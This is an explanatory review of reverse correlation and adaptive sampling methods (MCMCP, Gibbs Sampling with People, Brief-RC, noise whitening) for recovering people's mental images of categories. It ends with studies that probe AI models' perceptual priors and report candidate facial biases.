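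In one paper, raters judged the image of a religious believer much more favourably than that of an atheist. In the self-report version, 10 of the paper's 12 analyses reversed, with believers rated as more hostile and less trustworthy. Six of the 12 reversed in a follow-up in which each person rated both groups. Axt and colleagues suggest that people expect believers to look kind without being kind, and 76% of a small further sample agreed with a statement to that effect. Leaving out this paper and one on "infected" people, whose self-report version ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, raised the correlation between effect sizes to about 0.2.

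If that explanation is right, both methods gave correct answers, but one question was about how believers look and the other was about what they are like. Other disagreements could have less interesting causes. As many as 91% of the original studies used group images, so some of their findings may be false positives. Self-reports can also be wrong because people can hide their views, guess what the researcher wants or misjudge what influences them. The two sets of data also came from different people, sometimes years apart.

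A mismatch therefore can't show which method failed, and Axt and colleagues do not treat self-report as the truth. Agreement doesn't prove that either method is right, because raters who look at an image of a welfare recipient and respondents who answer a question about welfare recipients may know the same stereotype, whether or not the people who chose between the noisy faces believed it. To judge between the methods, a study would need individual images and self-reports from the same participants, plus a third measure, such as how those participants treat members of the group.

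## How many responses are needed, and what lowers the number?

To compare someone's image with what that person says or does, a researcher needs enough trials from that person to produce a readable image. The number of trials per person varies by a factor of more than 60 across published experiments.

In the letter S experiment, three people each judged 20,000 images over two weeks (Compton, Roop and colleagues, 2022, *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*). The search for hidden faces took about 10,500 trials per person. Vision research usually requires 5,000 to 10,000 trials (Duwell, Gurariy and Greenberg, 2024, *Optimal Noise Choice for Reverse Correlation Experiments Depends on the Base Image*). Social psychologists who use a base face use only 300 to 1,000. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* used 300 trials per person, and *Intergroup evaluative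 bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* used 400.

The accuracy formula derived earlier depends on the number of trials divided by the number of values that vary freely in the noise.

| Experiment | Trials per person | Free values in the noise | Trials per free value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter S in noise | 20,000 | 2,500 | 8 |
| Hidden face in noise | about 10,500 | 1,376 | 7.6 |
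| Typical study with a base face | 300–1,000 | 4,092 | 0.07–0.24 |

The two experiments without a base image collected nearly the same number of trials per free value. Studies with a base face collect far fewer, even though their noise has more free values. If internal and external noise are equal, 500 trials with 4,092 free values should give a squared correlation of only about 0.04 between a person's image and their template.

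These studies can still produce recognisable faces, partly because averaging the results of 50 participants who share a template raises the expected squared correlation to about 0.66. It also helps that most of the free values control fine detail. Of the 4,092 values, 3,072 belong to the finest of the five scales of gratings and only 252 to the three coarsest combined. If the template involves only those three scales and the researcher ignores the finer ones, 500 trials from one person give a squared correlation of about 0.39. The base face supplies the rest of the picture and shows the observer where the mouth and eyes are. A few hundred trials may therefore be enough to show that someone expects a smile, but probably not a particular wrinkle.

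### How quickly does the image improve?

Lick, Carpinella and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies*, measured how much the images improve with more trials. They laid noise over a picture of a body seen from behind, with proportions midway between a typical man's and a typical woman's. Thirty-six students saw up to 700 pairs of these noisy images and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a woman. The researchers made a "female" image from each student's chosen pictures and a "not female" image from the rejected ones, using the first 100, 300, 500 or 700 trials. Another 369 people rated the images, and each person saw only images made from the same number of trials.

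Raters called 55% of the "female" images female after 100 trials, 63% after 300, and 65% after both 500 and 700. They called 74% of the "not female" images male after 100 trials, and between 80% and 82% at the three later points. The images improved significantly between 100 and 300 trials, but no later improvement was significant.

Lick and colleagues caution that 300 trials may not be enough for other categories. Bodies differ mainly in their outline, which coarse noise can capture, while faces also differ in texture and colouring. A template with few important features would explain the early levelling off, because its image would soon be nearly as accurate as it could get. But boredom could also explain it, since the students had already made 300 similar choices before the last 400 trials. Comparing images from each student's first 300 and last 300 trials would help separate these explanations.

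Inattention costs more than the number of careless trials suggests. Suppose an observer follows their template on a share *a* of the trials and presses keys at random on the rest. The random trials add nothing to the true part of the image, which shrinks to *a* times its length, while the sampling error stays about the same. Because accuracy depends on the square of that length, N trials are worth only

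*a*² × N

fully attentive ones. If half the responses are random, 1,000 trials are worth 250. If three-quarters are random, they are worth about 63.

More trials can make the image worse. If an observer is attentive for 300 trials and then presses at random for another 700, *a* = 0.3 and the whole session is equivalent to only 90 attentive trials, so stopping at 300 would have given a better image. By the same formula, a short extra block of trials improves the image only if the observer's attentiveness during it is more than half their previous average.

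Fewer trials are enough to show that responses were not random. In simulations by Brinkman and colleagues, infoVal passed 1.96 after 100 trials, even when up to half the responses were random. The miscalculated scores made this threshold too easy to reach. Even an image with a correctly calculated score above 1.96 could be mostly sampling error.

### Estimating fewer things

Researchers need fewer trials if they either assume something about the template, which leaves less to estimate, or get more information from each response. Compton and colleagues also distinguish methods that researchers apply after collecting the data from those that change the stimuli beforehand. Methods applied afterward can improve old experiments as well as new ones.

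The simplest way to lower the number of responses needed is smoothing. Gosselin and Schyns blurred their raw images, which removes pixel-to-pixel variation on the assumption that it is sampling error. If the template does contain fine detail, blurring removes that too, and more trials will not recover it.

A more careful version builds smoothness into the regression. *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception* applies it to sound, where the template has a weight for each combination of time and frequency. The regression maximises how well the weights explain the responses, minus a penalty based on the squared differences between neighbouring weights. Without the penalty, a regression with so many weights mostly fits chance patterns in its trials and predicts new responses badly. In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, a smoothing constraint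 made the model fit two observers' original trials less well but predict their other trials better.

Sparse methods instead assume that a few numbers can describe the template, even if most pixels have nonzero weight. For example, a large soft blotch covers hundreds of pixels, but a few broad waves of light and dark can describe it.

Mineault and colleagues developed a sparse version of logistic regression in 2009. It subtracts from the fit a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, so a weight is set to exactly zero unless it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Roop and colleagues report that this reduced the number of trials needed for an image of equal quality by about 80%. In their own simulations, the method did very well when the observer was perfectly consistent but about as badly as ordinary averaging when the responses were noisy, so the reduction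 may not apply to most human observers.

Roop and colleagues propose a method from *compressive sensing*, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. For the letter S, it works as follows:

1. Describe each noise pattern as a sum of cosine waves of different widths and directions. A picture of 50 by 50 pixels becomes 2,500 coefficients, one for each wave, so no information is lost.
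2. Average each coefficient over the "yes" trials and subtract its average over the "no" trials.
3. Keep the largest of these differences, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. Keeping 64 worked best in the simulations.
4. Add up the remaining waves to make a picture.

Without the third step, the result would be exactly the ordinary classification image. All of the saving therefore comes from discarding small coefficients.

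The accuracy formula helps explain why this works. Suppose the template consists of 64 equally strong waves and the observer has no internal noise. After 1,000 trials, each of their averages is typically about three standard errors from zero, so most of the 64 stand out from the other 2,436. If the same template strength were spread evenly over all 2,500 waves, each average would typically be half a standard error from zero, and no cutoff could separate signal from chance.

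In a simulation with no internal noise, the method produced as good an S from 1,000 trials as ordinary averaging did from 10,000. It also beat ordinary averaging when the simulated responses were noisy. The researchers used additional simulated data to choose how many waves to keep. A real experiment would need extra trials for this, although keeping 64 was best under all the conditions they tried.

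They then reanalysed the responses of the five people who had looked for hidden faces. For each person, they estimated the template from four-fifths of the trials and used it to predict the responses in the remaining fifth. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on "yes" trials and "no" trials. Guessing would score 50% on average. Compressive sensing predicted better than both ordinary averaging and sparse regression for all five people. The largest gain over ordinary averaging was from 56% to 61%.

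The 61% may be close to the best possible accuracy for that observer. If the linear model holds, the observer said "yes" about half the time, and ρ² was about 0.11, then an ordinary image based on some 8,400 trials would predict only 56% of responses, and even the exact template would predict only about 61%. Showing the same stimuli twice would have given a more reliable estimate of this maximum.

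The human results show that compressive sensing extracts more information from the same responses, but not that 1,000 human trials can replace 10,000. The comparison slightly favoured compressive sensing because the researchers used all of each person's trials to choose how many waves to keep. This probably made little difference, since there were only ten settings to choose from.

A template's sparsity also depends on the building blocks used to describe it. A single bright dot takes one pixel to describe but many cosine waves, and sparse regression did better than compressive sensing in a simulation with a dot as the template. Roop and colleagues warn that the method gives a sparse answer even if the template isn't sparse. *Sampling Enhanced Reverse Correlation for the Reconstruction of Latent Representations* (2022) reports that *autoencoders*, neural networks that learn to compress examples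 and rebuild them, can reduce the number of trials to a tenth. Autoencoders may bias the result more, because they can rebuild well only what resembles the examples they learned from.

### Choosing better noise

Compton and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of trials without assuming anything about the template. In any set of random noise patterns, some resemble each other by chance, so the responses to them partly repeat the same information. *Whitening* mathematically removes these chance correlations before participants see the patterns. In a simulation of the letter S experiment, 5,000 whitened trials produced an image that correlated 0.89 with the template. Unwhitened noise needed 40,000 trials to match that, so whitening reduced the number of trials by 87.5%.

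The saving would probably be much smaller with human observers. By the accuracy formula, a perfectly consistent observer needs about 15,000 ordinary trials to reach 0.89, not 40,000. The extra trials may have been necessary because the unwhitened patterns also varied in overall brightness, a variation that Compton and colleagues' procedure removes. If the template is not balanced between light and dark, this variation affects responses much as internal noise does. A researcher could remove it without whitening by giving every pattern the same average brightness.

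Whitening also cannot reduce the error that internal noise causes. Extending the accuracy formula to whitened noise suggests that whitening reduces the number of trials needed by about two-thirds if the observer is perfectly consistent, but by only about a third if internal and external noise are equal. Both figures apply when there are more trials than free values. Compton and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks when the free values greatly outnumber the trials, as they do in most studies with a base face.

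Another approach is to match the noise to the base image. In simulations, Duwell and colleagues found that noise worked best when its features were similar to those of the base image. White noise contains a lot of fine detail, so if the task depends on large shapes, most of the variation has no effect on the observer's decision.

Duwell and Greenberg (2025), in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*, turned this into a general method. Their program takes samples of different sizes from the base images and combines them into noise with nearly the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as those images. In simulated tasks with striped patterns and smiling faces, this noise produced readable images within 1,000 trials.

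The first test on people came a year later, in Duwell and Greenberg's (2026) *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments Revealing Differences in Object Grouping*. Observers judged which way two rectangles were tilted, and on some trials something covered part of the rectangles. Eight people did a version in which the rectangles differed in brightness, and seven did one in which a thin outline surrounded one of them. Each experiment included 3,750 trials with tailored noise and 3,750 with white noise. Fewer than 1,000 of the tailored-noise trials were enough to produce a readable image, but even all 3,750 white-noise trials were not.

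This is better evidence than a simulation, though the test covered only simple shapes. Tailored noise also limits what the image can show. In the 2025 simulations, the noise's mixture of coarse and fine detail affected which features stood out.

### More faces per trial

A choice between two faces provides very little information. Schmitz and colleagues therefore introduced the *Brief-RC*, in which participants pick the best match from 12 or 20 noisy faces shown at once. With more faces to choose from, one of them is more likely to resemble what the participant has in mind.

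Under the linear model, the best of 12 faces, made from six noise patterns and their negatives, matches the template about twice as well on average as the better of a single pattern and its negative. Accuracy depends on the square of this advantage, so one trial with 12 faces could replace about 4.3 ordinary two-face trials, and one with 20 faces about 5.6. These estimates assume that people compare all the faces, and do so as consistently as they compare two.

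In the first experiment, 66 Americans chose the most Chinese-looking face in each trial. Everyone saw 720 noisy faces, either in 360 trials of two (the ordinary method) or in 60 trials of 12 or 36 trials of 20 (the Brief-RC). Raters then judged how Chinese the image produced from each participant's choices looked, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.13 for the ordinary method and 3.39 for the Brief-RC. Neither this difference nor the difference in infoVal was significant, but the Brief-RC took about 6 minutes instead of 11.

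The second experiment had 300 participants and 252 raters. Schmitz and colleagues compared the methods after equal time, equal numbers of trials and equal numbers of faces. The table gives the averages for individual images.

| What was equal | Rating, 2 faces | Rating, 12 or 20 faces | infoVal, 2 faces | infoVal, 12 or 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (5 and 10 minutes) | 2.28 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
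| Trials (90 and 167) | 2.15 | 2.75 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| Faces seen (about 1,050) | 2.31 | 2.64 | 1.22 | 0.80 |

Raters preferred the Brief-RC images in all three comparisons. Measured by infoVal, the Brief-RC was better after the same number of trials, no different after the same time, and worse after the same number of faces. The last result is roughly what the linear model predicts, since 90 trials of 12 faces should be about as informative as 390 ordinary trials, and the ordinary group completed 526.

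The Brief-RC's results were more disappointing when both methods were given equal time. In ten minutes, participants completed about 240 trials with 12 faces or 526 with two, so the Brief-RC should have collected about twice as much information. Participants were probably less consistent when comparing 12 faces, which also had to be smaller to fit on the screen. Showing 20 faces worked about as well as showing 12, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend 12.

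They suggest that infoVal and the raters' judgments may reflect different parts of the face. For instance, consistent choices about the jaw would raise infoVal, but raters might look mainly at the eyes. The average infoVal stayed below 1.96 for every method in both experiments, so producing dependable individual images takes more trials than these participants completed, even with the Brief-RC.

### Testing the assumptions on held-out responses

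Researchers can test most of these assumptions by estimating the template from some of the trials and predicting the responses on the rest. To test smoothing, they can repeat this with several amounts of blur. If predictions get worse beyond a certain amount, the blur is removing detail that the observer uses. To test sparsity, they can vary the number of coefficients they keep and the type of building block, such as cosine waves or single pixels. They need a third set of trials for the final score, because the best of many settings will score slightly too high on the trials used to choose it.

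An assumption built into the stimuli needs a different test. If tailored noise contains no fine detail, an image made from it may predict other responses to tailored noise well, even if the observer would use fine detail if it were available. The held-out trials should therefore include other kinds of noise. Held-out trials with a second base face would also show whether the first one had distorted the template. Researchers can test whitening by collecting some trials with whitened noise and some without, and checking which set better predicts new responses to ordinary noise.

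The most useful test of the Brief-RC would be to use a participant's image to predict that person's choices between two faces. If the participant looks at only three or four of the 12 faces on each trial, the image will be less accurate and will predict those choices poorly.

These tests are least informative in short experiments, where the assumptions matter most. The standard error of the accuracy is about half a percentage point with 10,500 trials, each predicted once, but about three points with 300, so a gain like the one from 56% to 61% would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single person. Researchers can pool many participants' results to choose one setting for everyone, but this assumes that the participants' templates are about equally smooth or sparse.

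## What is gained when responses choose the next stimulus?

Brief-RC gets more information from each trial by showing more faces at once, but the faces are still random, so a participant who has made 500 choices sees the same kind of face as on the first trial. Adaptive methods use each response to choose the next stimulus, so later stimuli can be closer to the participant's concept.

### Why random stimuli waste trials

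Suppose a stimulus fits a category only if each of its features falls within a particular fifth of its range. One random stimulus in 125 fits if there are three features, but only about one in two million fits if there are nine. An observer could then answer "no" to thousands of random stimuli without revealing much about the category.

Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, used stick-figure animals described by nine numbers. Each animal occupied only a small region of the space needed to draw giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, so almost any figure chosen in advance would have been a poor example of that animal.

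A base image avoids the problem by starting close to the category, but the result then depends on that image. For example, the same observer produced a smile from one base face and a frown from another. An adaptive method could start from either face and move the mouth towards the observer's ideal.

Sorting stimuli into two categories also reveals only the boundary between them, not where their centres lie. Sanborn and colleagues show this with an example similar to this one. Suppose one person expects cats to score −1 on some feature and dogs +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, while another expects −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 2. If x is an animal's score, the log-odds that it is a dog are 2x for both people. They would sort every animal with the same probabilities while picturing very different cats and dogs, so no number of sorting trials could tell the two people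 apart. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that classification images are much more efficient for finding the boundary, even in pictures with 10,000 pixels, where their own method would be impractical.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo with People

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that explore a probability distribution by proposing random changes and accepting or rejecting each one. Normally a computer calculates whether to accept. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, gave that step to a person. Their method, MCMCP, works as follows:

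1. Start with any stimulus and call it the current one.
2. Change its features by random amounts to make a new stimulus. Any change must be as probable as the reverse change.
3. Show both stimuli, in random positions, and ask which one belongs to the category.
4. Make the chosen stimulus the current one and go back to step 2.

The sequence of current stimuli is a *chain*. Its first part depends on the starting point, so researchers discard it as *burn-in* and treat the rest as samples of what the person has in mind.

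This works if people's choices follow the *Barker rule*:

P(choose new) = p(new) / (p(new) + p(old))

Here p is the person's *category distribution*, which gives how probable each stimulus is as a member of the category. Suppose there are only two stimuli, A and B, and A is three times as probable as B. The person leaves A for B a quarter of the time and B for A three-quarters of the time. If the chain spends 300 of 400 trials at A, it moves from A to B about 75 times in those trials, and from B to A about 75 times in the other 100. The moves balance, so the chain continues to spend three-quarters of its time at A.

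The same argument covers any number of stimuli. Suppose the chain is at each stimulus x a share p(x) of the time, and let q be the chance of proposing a move from x to y. The rate of moves from x to y is then

p(x) × q × p(y) / (p(x) + p(y))

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so for every pair, moves from x to y balance moves from y to x. The shares p(x) therefore stay the same once the chain reaches them. If the chain can get from any stimulus to any other, it will approach those shares from any starting point.

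Sanborn and Griffiths derive the Barker rule from the task. They assume the observer believes that exactly one of the two stimuli came from the category, has no prior reason to favour either, and considers them about equally common outside the category. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the new stimulus came from the category is then p(new) / (p(new) + p(old)). They also assume the observer chooses in proportion to this probability, which psychologists call *probability matching*. An observer trying to maximize accuracy would instead always pick the more probable stimulus.

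### What if people just pick the better one?

People often do choose more decisively than the Barker rule requires. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for this by raising each probability to a power γ:

P(choose new) = p(new)^γ / (p(new)^γ + p(old)^γ)

The chain then samples from a distribution proportional to p^γ, which has the same peaks as p but a different spread. If p is a bell curve, γ = 4 halves its standard deviation and γ = ¼ doubles it. Someone with a broad concept who chooses decisively can therefore produce the same distribution of samples as someone with a narrow concept who chooses less decisively. If a person chooses perfectly decisively, the chain climbs to a peak and stays there, so it shows a best example but none of the variation the person would accept.

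Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method against a known answer by teaching people a category. Participants learned to tell farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish of all heights. The bell curve had a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. Each person then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm, in three interleaved chains that started at different heights.

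The average heights in the chains closely matched the trained means. People trained on the more variable fish also produced more variable samples, but the spread tended to be too wide. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people misperceived the heights slightly or chose less decisively than they would under the Barker rule. They excluded eight of their 50 recruits because the chains never crossed, so the good match applies only to people whose chains appeared to converge.

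Continued testing can also change the concept. In a pilot study that put all the training first, one participant's chains converged and then drifted together, as if the participant's idea of a farm fish was changing. Mixing more training into the testing seemed to stop this. Natural categories need no training, but Sanborn and colleagues warn that fragile ones could drift in the same way, and that the drift would be harder to notice when stimuli have many features.

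Some other departures from the Barker rule do less damage. If people sometimes keep the old stimulus out of habit, every move becomes less likely by the same factor, so the moves still balance and the chain only slows down. In a simulation where the observer automatically took the new stimulus half the time, the peaks stayed roughly in place but the spread grew.

### Does it need fewer trials than reverse correlation?

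In 2012, Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn compared MCMCP with reverse correlation, using realistic happy and sad faces. MCMCP needed fewer trials and gave better estimates of both categories. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* describes this result and reports that the average of the faces in a chain became representative of the emotion sooner than the images from reverse correlation did. It also tests a version that moves between real photographs instead of generated faces, and reports that the averages look at least as good.

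Raters judged how well the faces in the 2012 comparison fitted the emotion. This is a sensible test for happiness, because nearly everyone agrees about what a happy face looks like. It could be misleading for trustworthiness, because other people would give low ratings to an accurate image of one person's unusual idea of a trustworthy face.

MCMCP is still slow. Yan, Chater and colleagues, in *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect*, consider it impractical for recovering one person's picture of an emotion because the chain takes so long to converge. This is partly because of the size of the random changes. The chain takes many trials to reach the category if the changes are small, but proposals are rarely accepted once it gets there if they are large. Blundell, Sanborn and Griffiths (2012), in *Look-Ahead Monte Carlo with People*, tried to make the search more efficient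 by adding information about which direction to move.

### One slider at a time

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the choice between two stimuli with a slider. In this method, GSP, the slider controls one feature, such as the lightness of a colour, while the others stay fixed. The participant moves the slider until the stimulus fits the category best. The next trial starts from that stimulus and varies another feature, and the trials cycle through all the features many times.

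A choice between two stimuli carries at most one bit of information, while a setting on a slider with 100 positions could carry up to 6.6. GSP also removes the random changes, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how large to make them.

Harrison and colleagues base the method on utility, which avoids the assumption that people deliberately choose at random. Each slider position i has a fixed utility u_i, and the participant perceives it with some added noise. The participant then picks the position whose noisy utility is highest. If the noise is independent at each position and follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), then

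P(choose i) = e^(γu_i) / Σ_j e^(γu_j)

The sum runs over all positions, and γ is larger when there is less noise. With only two positions, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^−γ(u_1 − u_2)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with γ as the scale. If the utility of a stimulus is the logarithm of its probability in the category, this two-position formula becomes the Barker rule with exponent γ. The derivation therefore justifies MCMCP, and it also covers criteria such as pleasantness, for which "membership" makes little sense.

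If a GSP chain runs for long enough, it approaches a distribution in which stimuli occur in proportion to e^(γ × utility), with the same kind of convergence as in MCMCP. Suppose the stimuli already follow this distribution. When the participant resets one feature, they choose each value in proportion to e^(γ × utility), given the other features. This redraws the feature from the distribution it already had, so the overall distribution doesn't change.

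Suppose three positions have utilities 0, 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the participant chooses them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With γ = 3, they choose the best position 95% of the time. Researchers who want the best example rather than the full range can imitate a high γ by *aggregation*, in which several people set the same slider and the next trial starts from their average. As the number of people grows, the method changes from sampling to optimising one feature at a time.

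Averaging people's answers fails when two different answers are good. If half the people set an apple's hue to red and half to green, the average on a standard colour wheel is yellow. Harrison and colleagues therefore also tried passing on the most common setting instead of the mean.

The pleasantness of musical chords has more than one peak. Harrison and colleagues asked 134 people to adjust three-note chords until they sounded as pleasant as possible. The two upper notes could take any pitch within about an octave of the lowest. The settings clustered around many combinations, including the major triad and one of its inversions. Averaging them into a single chord would have hidden these clusters, and a linear template couldn't represent them.

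### The colour experiment

Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on the colours people associate with eight words, such as "lavender", "eggshell" and "sunset". The three features were hue, saturation and lightness. For each word, they ran five chains of 30 steps with each method, starting from random colours, and different people responded at each step in a chain.

| Method | Participants | Responses per step | Total responses in the chains |
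|---|---|---|---|
| MCMCP | 57 | 1 | 1,200 |
| GSP | 53 | 1 | 1,200 |
| GSP with aggregation | 312 | 10 | 12,000 |

Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. Colours from GSP got higher ratings than those from MCMCP and improved faster, and aggregation raised the ratings further. Many of the MCMCP colours had little to do with the word.

Harrison and colleagues then checked whether the comparison had been unfair to MCMCP. Slider trials take longer, but GSP still did better when both methods used the same amount of participants' time. Trying five sizes of random change and three wordings of the question made little difference to MCMCP's results. Combining ten people's choices at each MCMCP step helped only slightly, because the combined choice still only selected one of two colours. When they averaged the later colours in the chains, MCMCP still gave the wrong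 colour for chocolate, eggshell and lavender.

The raters might also have favoured GSP because it concentrates on the best examples, while MCMCP explores more widely. As a check, other people rated 4,000 random colours, which gave an independent measure of how well each hue fitted each word. MCMCP had extra peaks at the wrong hues, such as red for "grass" and blue for "lemon", which wider exploration of the right colours would not produce.

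The result supports GSP for short chains and features that people can judge one at a time. Thirty binary choices may be too few to reach "lavender" from a random colour, so the wrong peaks probably come more from stopping the chains too early than from a flaw in the choices themselves.

### Faces from an image generator

A slider for a single pixel would be useless, so the face experiments used StyleGAN, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic photograph of an invented person. Harrison and colleagues found the ten combinations of these numbers that accounted for the most variation and gave each one a slider. Each slider changed many features at once.

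In one experiment, 293 people in the United States adjusted faces to look attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy or youthful. Each step used the average of five people's settings. According to 179 raters, going through the ten sliders once was enough to capture each category well. That took 50 responses per chain, compared with the hundreds that one person gives in an ordinary study with a base face.

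Much of this saving could come from the small number of sliders. If internal and external noise are equal, cutting the free values from 4,092 to ten would raise the squared correlation after 500 random trials from about 0.04 to about 0.94, according to the accuracy formula. Random faces from the same ten-slider generator might therefore have worked well too, at least where a linear template is adequate. The face experiments did not include this comparison.

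Albohn and colleagues' 2022 method for visualising individual people's ideas uses a realistic generator but does not choose stimuli adaptively. Participants sort randomly generated faces, for instance by whether they look trustworthy. The researchers then average the generator's numbers for each group of faces and subtract one average from the other, as is done with pixels in a yes/no task. The difference gives a direction in which any face can be changed, and larger changes along it make the trait stronger. This produces photorealistic images of one person's idea of the trait. The study was a proof of concept with trustworthiness and masculinity. Realistic images can also hide a poor estimate, because sampling error that would show up as blotches in a noise-based image appears instead as a small change to a facial feature, such as the nose.

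Other researchers use generators that give more control over the face. *Combining GAN with reverse correlation to construct personalized facial expressions* describes a well-known earlier study in which 15 Western and 15 East Asian observers sorted 4,800 random animations of a three-dimensional face into six emotions. The 2026 paper *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* applies reverse correlation to a detailed three-dimensional face model to design more varied faces for artificial agents, with trustworthiness as its main example. According to the paper, the stimuli should reflect the natural diversity of faces while allowing precise control of each feature.

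Yan and colleagues combine adaptive choice with a generator, a type of autoencoder. Chater and Sanborn explain in a conference abstract that this speeds up MCMCP by shrinking the search space and using what the network has learned about how real faces look.

What the generator has learned can also bias the results. If 80% of the positions in its space produce white faces, an observer who doesn't care about skin colour will pick white faces about 80% of the time, and the chain will seem to reveal a preference. Harrison and colleagues had people rate the generated faces and found that they reflected biases in StyleGAN's training photographs, which may have contributed to the many white faces in their results. Similarly, if the network has mostly learned young women and old men, a slider that makes a face more youthful may also make it more feminine.

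They recommend treating such results as exploratory and confirming them in controlled experiments that do not use the generator. A simpler check would be to run the same chains with simulated observers who choose at random, as infoVal does for noise stimuli. Only differences between the participants' chains and the simulated ones would be evidence about the participants.

### Whose concept does the chain contain?

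In most of these experiments, each person gave one response in a chain, which the next person then continued. This spreads the work and keeps people from seeing many nearly identical stimuli, but it can produce examples that don't match any one person's concept.

Suppose half the participants trust a face with a heavy brow and a smile, and the other half trust one with a light brow and no smile. If each person sets a slider to their own ideal whatever the rest of the face looks like, people from different groups will often set the brow and the mouth. Half the faces in the chain will then have a heavy brow without a smile or a light brow with one, which neither group wants. Averaging five people's settings at each step would be worse, because it would pull both features towards the middle.

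Harrison and colleagues treat differences between people as part of the noise in utility, so chains passed between people estimate what the group prefers as a whole. They also tested whether sharing chains affected the results by having people adjust recorded sentences to sound angry, happy or sad. The results were much the same whether people completed whole chains alone (110 people) or passed them between each other (57 people).

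This is good evidence for vocal emotion, where people largely share a concept, but weaker evidence for trustworthy faces, on which people agree much less. Chains completed by one person avoid mixing different people's concepts, but they require many more trials from that person.

### When chains get stuck

Chains that start in different places but end in the same place seem to confirm each other. R-hat, a standard check, compares variation between chains with variation within them. Values near 1 suggest that the chains cover the same range, and researchers commonly accept values up to 1.1.

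The R-hat check can't detect a region that no chain has visited. Suppose someone pictures apples as either red or green, and nothing in between looks right. A chain that starts among reddish colours proposes slightly browner ones, which the person rejects. If every chain starts on the red side, R-hat will be close to 1 even though green apples are missing. With a hue slider, the person could move from red to green in one trial. But if they picture green apples as smaller than red ones, a small red apple and a large green one may both look wrong, and changing one feature at a time might not lead from red apples to green ones.

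Sanborn and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tested whether people store one typical apple, orange or grape, or many examples of each. The samples seemed to form several clusters, which would be evidence against a single typical example. But people had accepted only 2.5% to 15% of the proposals, and simulations of three chains that had not yet converged produced similar clusters even though the simulated category had a single peak. They therefore treated the result as preliminary.

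Occasional large jumps and widely separated starting points make both errors less likely. Researchers also can't count every trial as separate evidence, because when a chain stays at one face for 40 trials, those trials mostly repeat the same information.

### AI models as observers

An AI model can take the participant's place and complete far more trials. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tried this with GPT-4 and six of the colour words, with colours written as numbers. They asked GPT-4 directly for a colour to match each word, asked it whether random colours fitted the word, and ran versions of MCMCP and GSP with it.

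The MCMCP version came closest to the human distribution for four of the six words. The GSP version converged much faster but usually matched people less well. Even the best distances were between 0.80 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Part of that distance may come from dividing the colours into 1,800 bins, because two modest samples from the same broad distribution would often fall in different bins.

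In August 2026, Cherep, Maes and Singh applied the approach to images in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B on 23 targets. Eight were impressions of faces, such as "trustworthy" and "criminal". The others concerned the look of artworks, whether photographs seemed authentic or manipulated, and what someone could do with an object, such as sit on it or throw it.

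For each of these four kinds of image, Cherep and colleagues trained 64 sliders for an image generator and kept ten whose effects they could recognise. The models used the sliders badly, moving them back and forth in tiny steps, so Cherep and colleagues combined the two human methods. Each trial changed one slider to a random value, and the model chose between the old image and the new one. Every combination of model and target had ten chains of 2,000 trials, for a total of 1.84 million choices.

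The first test of the procedure used Qwen3-VL and the eight colour words from the GSP experiment. After 2,000 trials per chain, the samples centred on a suitable colour for every word. Binary choices can therefore find the right region if there are enough of them and each changes only one feature.

In the main experiment, the strongest associations were often unsurprising. The models tended to put glasses on intelligent, hardworking and serious faces, and smiles on fun and trustworthy ones. More troublingly, when choosing attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking faces, all four models fell below 0.5, the point of no preference, on a slider labelled "East Asian". They also fell below 0.5 for these traits on a slider labelled "Masculine/Receding Hairline", which three of the four models raised for criminal faces.

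Software chose these labels by matching the images to a list of descriptions, and a language model refined the result. The next-best matches for the "East Asian" slider were bloodshot eyes and freckled skin, and those for the masculine slider included stubble and crow's feet. A model that responded negatively to bloodshot eyes might have lowered the "East Asian" slider regardless of what it associated with ethnicity. Cherep and colleagues call the findings candidate biases and attribute them to the generator, sliders and model together. A researcher could test the ethnic association with photographs that differ in ethnicity but are otherwise matched.

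Differences between the models are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash gave the most extreme results, with 0.87 on the masculine slider for criminal faces and 0.16 on the East Asian slider for attractive ones. It may have stronger associations, or it may choose more consistently, which would raise γ and push its samples towards the ends of the sliders. Showing each model the same pairs repeatedly would measure how consistently it chooses.

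Some chains also moved very little. For the artworks, Gemini accepted about 7% of proposals, so a typical slider changed only about 14 times in 2,000 trials. More than half of Gemini's artwork sliders and half of Qwen's had an R-hat above 1.5, while none of Claude's or GPT-5.4's did. The artwork results are therefore much less certain for Gemini and Qwen.

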